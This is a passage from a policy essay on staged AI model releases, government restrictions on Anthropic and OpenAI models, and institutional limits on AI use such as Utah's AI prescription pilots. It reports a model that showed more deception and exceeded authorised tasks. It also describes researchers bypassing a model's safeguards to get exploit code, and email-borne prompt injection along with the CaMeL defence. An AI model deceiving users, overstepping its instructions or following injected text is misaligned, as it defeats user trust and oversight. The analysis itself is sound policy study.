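Some of the benefit may have reached firms outside the project. Independent researchers, who often earn rewards for reporting flaws, had no access to the model. Mosk found that those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. They had apparently moved to software where they faced less competition. But the numbers are small. For researchers who had concentrated on Glasswing firms, the fall was about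 one flaw every two years, and part of it may have begun before the launch. Meanwhile, newcomers sent the Glasswing firms so many reports that the total from outsiders roughly tripled.

### The defenders who were not invited

Most people who need protection from AI-assisted attacks were not part of Glasswing. It included about 200 organisations after the June expansion. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools, which would mean that at most one in a thousand had access.

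That ratio understates the coverage, because Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others use. It estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A dentist's office that runs Windows can benefit from Microsoft's repairs without having Mythos Preview, as long as it installs the update.

Installing patches takes time, though. Landolt and colleagues use an industry estimate that software companies take about 63 days on average to remedy a known flaw. A three-month window would therefore leave about four weeks to find the flaw, write the patch and test it.

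User-led diffusion makes software updates harder to manage, because the AI tools that users bring in themselves also need protecting and may have nobody responsible for them. An IT department can update only the software it knows about. If an employee sets up the free AI agent OpenClaw on a work computer without telling anyone, the department may never learn that the agent needs an update. A very small firm may have no IT department, and its staff may put off updates for months.

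Automatic updates can solve part of this problem. Vendors deliver them the same way they deliver embedded AI, so a vendor can repair millions of computers without asking each customer to buy anything. Institutions take much longer to adopt defensive tools that they have to buy. A hospital that needs 12 months to purchase and install one has an 18 percent chance of being ready in time if the window lasts three months (bottom row of the table).

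Anthropic has since widened access in two steps. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that Mythos 5 would work inside Claude Security, its code-scanning product. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026), customers receive the results but cannot use the model directly. This lets Anthropic help more defenders without trusting each of them with the model. In October, Anthropic opened three levels of verified access to qualifying security professionals. Both steps came several months after the first partners got the model, and the second came after the release of GLM-5.3.

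People who don't install updates may be worse off after a defender-first release, because it gives attackers more published fixes to learn from. Mosk found that the number of Glasswing firms' flaws with public attack code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the rise in disclosures. Known attacks showed no matching rise in the first three months after disclosure. But an attack on a small firm is less likely to be publicly recorded than one on a government agency, and old computers can stay unpatched for years.

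### Where there is nothing to patch

Cybersecurity suits a defender-first release unusually well because a software fix usually lasts, costs almost nothing to copy, and can protect people who had no part in making it. Commey's formula could apply to other dangers, but only if early access lets somebody build a comparable defence.

In biology, the defence might be a vaccine, a drug or a better way to detect an outbreak, which takes a long time to develop and must then be made and distributed. Suppose a defence takes five years on average and attackers need one year to find a substitute model. A six-month window would then succeed about 8 percent of the time, and even an unlimited one would succeed only one time in six. A long restriction might still be worthwhile, but its value would come from keeping the capability away from dangerous people. In Commey's model, permanently controlled access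 does best when misuse is severe and substitutes are slow to arrive, but how slowly they arrive in biology is still unknown.

Some biological defences resemble a software patch. Companies that make DNA to order can check requests for dangerous sequences, and a developer could let them test their screening software against a new model before its release. If the model found a way to disguise a sequence, the companies might be able to update the software within weeks. That would protect against attackers who order from those companies, but not against anyone who could get the DNA elsewhere.

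Defender-first release is less suited to persuasion. If a model is unusually good at changing people's minds, giving it to election officials or social media companies first does not make voters harder to persuade. Those companies could use the time to learn to detect the model's writing, as OpenAI's research partners did with GPT-2. But a detector built for one model may fail on another, and recognising a text as AI-written doesn't stop it from being convincing. The delay could still postpone the harm, but it might give defenders little lasting advantage.

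## Whether developers and governments keep access restricted

Early access helps defenders only while everyone else lacks access. According to premise 5, developers and governments won't restrict access for long enough. In June 2026 the US government restricted leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and by July 9 the public could use most of them. Those weeks are the best test of the premise so far, but a restriction that ends quickly supports the premise only if it had not yet served its purpose.

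### The order of June 2

The government had already changed course more than once. President Biden's 2023 order made developers report on their most powerful models, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In May 2026 Trump postponed signing a new order on AI oversight because he was concerned it could weaken America's technological lead. He signed one less than two weeks later, as PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports.

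The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary process. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other "trusted partners" get the model, and the government helps choose those partners. The order states that none of this authorises mandatory licensing.

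The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports, including ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), often describe them as the time before public release. The order sets no limit on how long trusted partners may have exclusive access, so a developer could follow the process exactly and still keep the public waiting for months.

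### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners on June 9. On June 12, it received an export control directive barring foreign nationals in the United States or abroad from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government was recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

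The shutdown leaves little doubt that a developer can enforce a restriction on a hosted model if it has to. Anthropic cut off private and company accounts on the same day, and no employer, school or hospital had to do anything.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit.

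Anthropic was defending its own product, but some outsiders agreed. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former chief security officer at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. He told reporters he had found no risks beyond those that other public models, including Chinese ones, already posed. He added that a government hoping to beat China in AI could hardly have done anything dumber.

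Officials said much less in public. Their letter to Anthropic gave no specific details of the security concern. On the day of the directive, Anthropic said officials had so far given it only verbal evidence, although it had reviewed a report it believed had prompted the decision. ABC News traces the worry to April, when Anthropic warned that Mythos was unusually good at finding software flaws. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, accused Anthropic's chief executive of frightening Washington by describing the model as a cyber weapon, but conceded there was "some truth" in the warning.

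There is a reasonable argument for the government's caution. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, so only its safeguards keep the public from the more dangerous abilities. Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find a bypass that works for a wide range of attacks. Researchers got past the safeguards within three days of the release, and at first nobody could be sure how much further their method would go. Briefly stopping access while experts check is a sensible response to such a discovery.

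This argument doesn't explain why the directive singled out foreigners, since an American criminal could have used the same bypass. The government may have turned to export law mainly because officials could use it immediately. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. A developer with such checks could have kept serving Americans.

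The government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day, while some of Anthropic's other Glasswing partners waited longer for Mythos 5. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' method more than 99 percent of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access for testing, faster warnings about bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

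The restriction lasted long enough if its purpose was to close that particular gap. But if it was meant to keep attackers from getting this kind of help, no duration would have been enough, because models still on sale offered the same help. That failure supports premise 4, about substitutes, more than premise 5.

After the shutdown, Anthropic proposed its draft scale for rating bypasses. The scale considers how each bypass compares with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon method would score very low on the first criterion. An agreed scale might have spared Anthropic's customers the shutdown, but a company whose models are under review should not set it alone.

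### Thirteen days of GPT-5.6 for selected partners

OpenAI began a limited release of three GPT-5.6 models to about 20 companies on June 26, the same day Mythos 5 got its partial approval. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for about a month. OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release, but had not expected officials to approve customers one by one.

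Accounts differ slightly on how much control officials had. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company "shared" the partners' participation with the government, while Axios and others report that the government approved the partners. OpenAI also called the arrangement voluntary. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced it with the words "Bad news" and, according to a memo quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), told staff it was "not our preferred long term model".

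Sol, the most powerful of the three models, gave officials some reason for concern. On ExploitBench, the browser-hacking test, it was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. In tests on Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, and on Firefox, it found bugs and some of the components of an attack, but did not build a complete exploit unaided. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below its highest risk level for hacking, but acknowledged that people might combine the model with other tools in ways its tests had not covered.

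OpenAI's main objection was that government approval should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from defenders and ordinary users. Its own announcement supports the point about ordinary users, since the restriction also covered Terra, a mid-range model that performed about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price. Customers without Terra could still use GPT-5.5, but had to pay twice as much for similar work. Withholding Terra seems to have done little for security, unless the model was much better at hacking than its general performance suggests.

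CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, ran more tests, and OpenAI sent experts to Washington to answer CAISI's questions. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reported on July 8 that the department had approved a wide release. The public got the models on July 9 (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*).

### What the dates show

The table sets these restrictions beside Anthropic's earlier decision to keep models like Mythos from the public.

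| Restriction | Who required it | Began | Ended | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No public model of the Mythos class | Anthropic | April 7 | June 9, with Fable 5 | 63 days |
| Fable 5 offline | US government | June 12 | July 1 | 19 days |
| Mythos 5 offline | US government | June 12 | June 26, for some US organisations | 14 days |
| GPT-5.6 limited to about 20 partners | OpenAI, at the government's request | June 26 | July 9 | 13 days |

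The government's restrictions were all shorter than the 30 days in the June order, but the periods are not directly comparable. The directive against Anthropic was an export control, not part of the voluntary process. GPT-5.6 was limited to trusted partners for 13 days after about a month of government previews, so the government had about six weeks between its first look at the model and the public release.

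The longest restriction, which Anthropic chose for itself, lasted more than 60 days. After it ended, Anthropic still limited some access, and in October security professionals had to pass its checks to use Mythos 5. As with the banking exemption for encryption, this remaining restriction may be easier to maintain because most people can use nearly everything else the model offers.

Nobody outside the government can say whether officials lifted their restrictions because the models had passed or because of pressure, since officials had not published what the models needed to pass. Researchers signed open letters calling for Fable 5's return, and members of Congress from both parties wrote on June 18 to demand the legal justification for the restrictions, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), which advises businesses on technology. Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s top models are back* notes that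 Fable 5 returned just as a Chinese model matched a leading American one on important cybersecurity tests. The timing fits premise 5, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the government's tests of the models were over.

There is also little evidence about what people did while they had no access, and neither company seems to have published figures on where its users went. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so many of its users probably went back to what they had used before. Anthropic's other models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed online. The directive did not cover the older Mythos Preview, but Glasswing's defenders lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, while attackers who had never had it were no worse off.

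### When developers hold themselves back

Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

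This is good evidence against a strong version of premise 5, in which a developer with a finished model always releases it. But OpenAI gave up fairly little by withholding the model. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited about a month longer than planned for an upgrade. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withhold the model, because one that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product. A harder test would be whether a developer withholds a model that customers would love and that is dangerous mainly to other people.

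Anthropic seemed to move in the opposite direction in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Since 2023 it had promised to hold back more capable models if its safety measures could not keep up. The organisers of a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited this decision, according to The Next Web.

A developer's promise to pause on its own is hard to keep, because rivals can carry on and take its customers. If those rivals are less careful, the pause may not make the world safer. But breaking or dropping the promise gives every other developer a reason to doubt that anyone will hold back.

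Less than two months later, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and kept it from the public. Its behaviour in April was therefore more cautious than its February policy change suggested. The restriction also benefited the company by drawing attention to the model and limiting demand while computing power was scarce. These benefits don't mean that Anthropic's security reasons were insincere, but they mean nobody knows what the company would do if restraint were expensive.

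### Why withdrawal costs more than delay

A developer that delays a model gives up some revenue and may lose customers to a rival that releases first. Withdrawing a released model has the same drawbacks and also disrupts existing users. Businesses have built the model into their software, people have learned how to get good results from it, and some have changed their subscriptions to use it. Unlike people waiting for an unreleased model, these users know exactly what they have lost.

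Withdrawing a model can cost a developer much more than delaying its release. Suppose a new model brings in $10 million a day. A 19-day delay and a 19-day withdrawal each cost the developer $190 million, but if the withdrawal also persuades 5 percent of customers to leave for a year, the developer loses about another $183 million. These figures are invented, but most of the extra cost of a withdrawal comes from customers who no longer trust the service, and that loss continues after the model returns.

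Users can also force a developer to reverse a withdrawal. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many people were attached to GPT-4o, and after an outcry OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT six months later, when far fewer people were using it. OpenAI had not first removed the model for safety reasons, and users might accept a withdrawal more readily if they believed the model was dangerous.

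User-led diffusion makes it harder to restrict a model after release, because people can come to depend on it before any institution has decided whether they should. An employee using a private account may not have the contract or replacement plan that a company may have when it buys a model itself, so if access is restricted, the employee complains to the developer. It is therefore easiest to restrict a model before its release, but that is also when the developer knows least about how people will use it.

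Narrow restrictions are less disruptive. Fable 5's safeguards, for example, leave most of its users' work unaffected. Anthropic could not take this approach under the June directive, because the directive concerned who could use the models rather than what the models could do.

### Who decides when a stage ends

As of December 2026, no US federal law requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* reported that all the major American developers had agreed to voluntary testing before release, and that CAISI had carried out more than 40 assessments. The June order added another voluntary process, which officials finished in early August and explained to selected companies on August 4. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not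 plan to publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still secret in mid-October.

Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who have heard officials describe it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a risk to national security, but that officials have not clearly defined either condition. A developer can submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days, during which the developer's own employees would have limited access to it. This limit would extend the government's reach to internal use, which other rules often do not cover.

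Formally, the developer still decides when to release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the process is voluntary in name only, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. That fits how GPT-5.6's restricted stage ended, with OpenAI waiting for the Commerce Department. But Axios found that OpenAI had been working with the government on the release since before the directive against Anthropic, so fear of the same treatment can't explain all of its cooperation.

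The secrecy matters for premise 5 because officials can drop an unpublished rule without anyone noticing, or enforce it against one company and not another. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. A rule that applied equally to every developer would also solve part of the problem with one developer pausing alone.

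State laws require developers to disclose information about their frontier models, but not to get permission to release them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. OpenAI has proposed writing such state laws into federal law and then overriding the state versions, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

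The European Union doesn't require approval before release either. Under its AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to fine developers that refuse up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike the American directive, this power comes from a published law written for AI, and developers can challenge the fines in court.

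Europe can therefore take a model off its own market, but it has less say over when its defenders get early access to an American model. The Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos on June 1, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The June order lets the US government help select the trusted partners for later models, and Axios could not establish whether foreign governments would qualify.

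Open-weight models appear to fall outside the American framework (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The exemption may help smaller companies compete, although some of them worry that customers will prefer models the government has reviewed. It also lets an American developer publish a model's weights without going through even the voluntary review.

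## Limiting what AI may do when everyone already has it

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can control who has the model. Some uses of it can still be restricted, contrary to premise 6's claim that nothing is then left to gate. Anyone with a downloaded model can ask it to assess a rash, choose shares to trade or plan a company's payments. But turning the answer into a prescription, a trade or a payment also takes legal authority, access to someone's data or permission to use someone's computer system. Governments and institutions can withhold these however widely the model has spread.

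### Acne prescriptions in Utah

On October 5, 2026, the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its AI prescribes acne treatments to adults in Utah. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month. Patients verify their identity, answer questions and scan their face from five angles. Within about 15 minutes, the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. The AI can prescribe only preapproved topical treatments for mild to moderate acne, and anything else goes to a human clinician.

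Physicians check less as the pilot goes on. They approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third stage, physicians review only a sample. Accounts differ on how often these reviews happen. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. According to the company's description, quoted in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), physicians do the second-stage reviews at least weekly, and in the third stage they review 10 percent of each month's prescriptions, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician.

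To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement between the AI and physicians, no serious harm to any patient, and written approval from the state. The first two stages must last at least four and eight weeks, so the third cannot begin before December 28. The agreement target is not very demanding, since Nolla says clinicians had already agreed with more than 96 percent of the AI's recommendations before the pilot.

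The requirement of no serious harm can detect only fairly common problems. If 3 percent of patients suffered serious harm, the chance of seeing no case among the first 100 would be 0.97^100, or about 5 percent. A first stage with no serious harm therefore makes a rate above 3 percent unlikely, but it could easily miss a rate of 1 percent. Sampling is weaker still. If the app issued 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five were wrong, a random 10 percent sample would have about a 41 percent chance of including any of them. These checks may be good enough for acne creams, which rarely do serious harm, but not for drugs where a rare mistake can kill.

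The state controls the pilot through a contract. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* explains that practising medicine ordinarily requires a state licence. Nolla has a temporary exception. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months and covers only the service described in Nolla's proposal. Nolla is exploring birth control prescriptions, but its AI could not issue them under this agreement without the state's written consent. The company also may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs.

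An earlier Utah pilot suggests that AI systems do not move through these stages automatically. In the pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. A physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system can act alone, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that results from the first five months came out in May. Tanner's *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (2026) reports that a practitioner was still authorising every request in November.

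That could reflect caution or a shortage of patients. The state's medical licensing board had wanted to go further, and recommended in April that Utah suspend the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incidents about three months into the pilot, but also no robust evidence of benefits.

### Why free chatbots don't undermine the pilot

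People in Utah could ask a chatbot about acne long before the pilot, and it might well have suggested the same cream. But a pharmacist needs a prescription from someone legally allowed to prescribe. Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026) notes that pharmacists must also be able to recognise AI-issued prescriptions, so the pharmacy is a second point where access is controlled. Even a better chatbot or a perfect copy of Nolla's model would have no authority to prescribe, so neither could replace the service.

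Prescription requirements cover only some drugs. Since 2016, Americans have been able to buy a low-strength adapalene gel, an effective acne treatment, without a prescription, so they can act on free advice to use it by going to a shop. Patients can also lie to an app to get a drug, as they can to a doctor. When outside testers attacked Doctronic's system, they found potential vulnerabilities, although the state concluded that the safeguards protected typical users and prevented the system from dispensing controlled drugs.

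It is also unclear whether Utah has all the authority it is granting. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. If Nolla's app counts as a medical device, it may need FDA clearance.

### Orders on a stock exchange

Financial regulators also control how software is used. Anyone can write or download a program that trades shares, but its orders must go through a broker to reach an American stock exchange. Under the Market Access Rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2010, the broker's systems must check orders before they reach the exchange and block those that exceed the customer's credit limit or appear to be mistakes. The broker must control these checks, so a customer cannot simply switch them off. The same checks apply to orders from a person, a conventional program or an AI agent.

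But the checks have to be good. In August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million, and the SEC later fined it $12 million for inadequate controls. The broker was the right place for checks, but Knight's were badly built. Even good checks would not stop an investor from losing money on a chatbot's bad tip if each order was within the limits.

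### Bans, approved tools and permissions at work

An employer controls its own data and systems, though it cannot license anyone to practise medicine. It can ban AI tools, offer approved ones, or restrict which of these data and systems any tool can access.

Samsung banned generative AI on company devices in 2023 after staff uploaded internal source code to ChatGPT. An employer can enforce such a ban by blocking websites on its own computers, but not on an employee's phone. Good studies of workplace bans are scarce, partly because researchers have to ask people to admit breaking a rule. The closest evidence is Italy's national block on ChatGPT, after which programmers' output seemed to recover within days. A ban on one risky tool can still give the employer time to examine it, as it did when the software company Valere banned OpenClaw.

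Offering an approved tool gives the employer a say over contract terms and data storage. It also tends to go with more AI use. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations. Where employers encouraged chatbots, 83 percent of workers had used them, compared with 47 percent elsewhere. Part of the difference may be due to employers encouraging chatbots where they are most useful. The comparison also does not show whether people with an approved tool stop using their private accounts, which matters most to an employer worried about leaks.

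Restricting permissions works differently, because the check is in the system that the AI needs to access. Suppose a company has an agent that handles invoices. The agent gets its own account, which can open invoices but not payroll records. It can pay approved suppliers up to $500 at a time and $2,000 a day, and a person must approve anything above those limits. The payment system applies the limits to the account, so they still hold if the company switches to another developer's model or to one it has downloaded. Without the daily limit, a faulty agent could make a hundred $500 payments, much as Knight's software sent millions of orders.

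Permissions alone do not prevent an agent from misusing access it legitimately has. An attacker can hide instructions in an email, and an agent that reads the email may follow them and send out a confidential file. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a defence called CaMeL that does not rely on the model to spot the trick. One model plans the task from the user's request alone. A second model reads the untrusted text but cannot use tools. Conventional software tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks forbidden actions, such as sending a private file to an address that appeared in a stranger's email.

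On a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, the system completed 77 percent of tasks with proven security guarantees, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected agent. For many businesses that is a small drop in performance, but somebody has to write the security policies, and the guarantees cover only what those policies forbid.

These limits fail when the AI acts outside the account they apply to. If an employee gives OpenClaw their own password, the company's systems may not be able to tell the agent from the employee. The employer could reduce the damage by giving staff less access, but this would slow their ordinary work.

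Copying is the other main way permissions fail. Once an employee pastes a customer list into a personal chatbot account, the employer's permissions no longer protect that copy. Software on work computers can block some pasting, but it cannot stop someone from photographing the screen with a phone. Permissions are therefore better at controlling what AI does than at keeping secrets from it. An approved tool may do more to protect secrets, because it removes much of the reason to copy data elsewhere.

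### When the signature is a formality

A doctor can describe a patient to a free chatbot, accept its suggestion and sign the prescription. The pharmacist sees an ordinary prescription from a licensed doctor. Every legal requirement may have been met, yet the AI has made the decision.

People who check an AI's work tend to follow it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to about 45 percent. The radiologists were working in their own specialty and knew they were taking part in a study.

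Legal responsibility encourages people to check AI output, but it often takes effect only after a mistake has been made. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The opposing lawyers had looked for the cases and could not find them, but most prescriptions and performance reviews have no opponent to check them.

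Liability can push professionals towards agreeing with the AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes an experiment in which 652 adults, acting as mock jurors, read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When the case involved no AI, 56.3 percent sided with the patient, compared with 72.9 percent when an AI had flagged the bleed. A radiologist who overrules an AI therefore risks looking worse if the AI was right. But when the jurors learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, the share siding with the patient fell to 48.8 percent.

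A second study found that about 75 percent of participants sided against a radiologist who read the scan only after the AI flagged it, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist read it both before and after. Making an independent judgment first may protect the patient and also help the doctor in court.

Utah is trying to write this distinction into law. A draft from November 24 would require that a provider evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, and be free to reject it. Checking only a sample of outputs would not count, and neither would checking them afterwards or a review by someone with too many cases or too little time.

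By that definition, only the first stage of Nolla's pilot includes meaningful review. The draft would allow systems without such review only under temporary agreements like Nolla's. Hospitals would also have to record who may act on the output of each AI tool they run. Those records would not cover a doctor's private chatbot, so with user-led diffusion, even complete records could omit the actual source of a decision.

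### People who need nobody's permission

Gates of this kind protect decisions that institutions make or carry out. They do little when the harm requires no licence, data or account. For example, no gate stops a man from taking a dangerous dose of an over-the-counter drug on a chatbot's advice. No gate stops a scammer from writing to strangers from an ordinary email address either, although the victim's bank may still stop the payment.

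Hackers are a special case because they break into systems instead of asking for permission. Limiting what each account can do still helps. An attacker who takes over the invoice agent above gets access to invoices and a $2,000 daily allowance, but not to the payroll. But a model that finds a flaw in the permission system can get past all such limits. Premise 6 is therefore wrong about prescriptions, trades and payments, but much closer to the truth about people who can do harm with only a model's answer.

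### Whether organisations set the pace

If acting with AI so often depends on institutions, their pace may matter more than the technology's. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast that transformation happens. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that do not depend on keeping models away from people.

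Doctronic's pilot fits this view. The company had a working system, yet a practitioner was still authorising every renewal many months later. Kapoor and colleagues do not think all such delay is good. They ask whether drug testing could be faster, and criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

The strongest reply is that AI may remove the bottleneck. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous writer theahura (2026) reports having heard no reason why AI could not do any particular human job, including managing other AIs. If it can, a new company could have AI do most of its work and management from the start. It would have few staff to retrain and no old procedures to replace, and it could take customers from slower rivals. The pace of adoption would then depend on how quickly such companies could grow, and much less on the habits of established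 organisations.

This objection is serious in fields such as software and marketing, where a company needs little official permission to operate. It is weaker in medicine, because being able to do a doctor's job does not make doing it legal. An AI-run clinic would need the same exemption as Nolla.

But governments can grant exemptions faster than hospitals change their habits, especially when patients face high prices and long waits. Utah has already done so, and a draft bill from Senator Cassidy would have Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for older people, test paying for AI that performs a clinical function on its own. Criminals are a different problem for Kapoor and colleagues' view, because no approval process slows them down. A few fast-moving attackers could do a great deal of damage while everyone else was adapting, even though they would not disprove a claim about society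 as a whole.

AI use can also spread within institutions that are slow to decide whether to allow it. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, warns that when organisations do nothing, "the tools arrive anyway and the habits decide how they get used". A hospital that spends two years deciding whether AI may draft its discharge letters may find that its doctors have been signing AI-written letters for most of that time.
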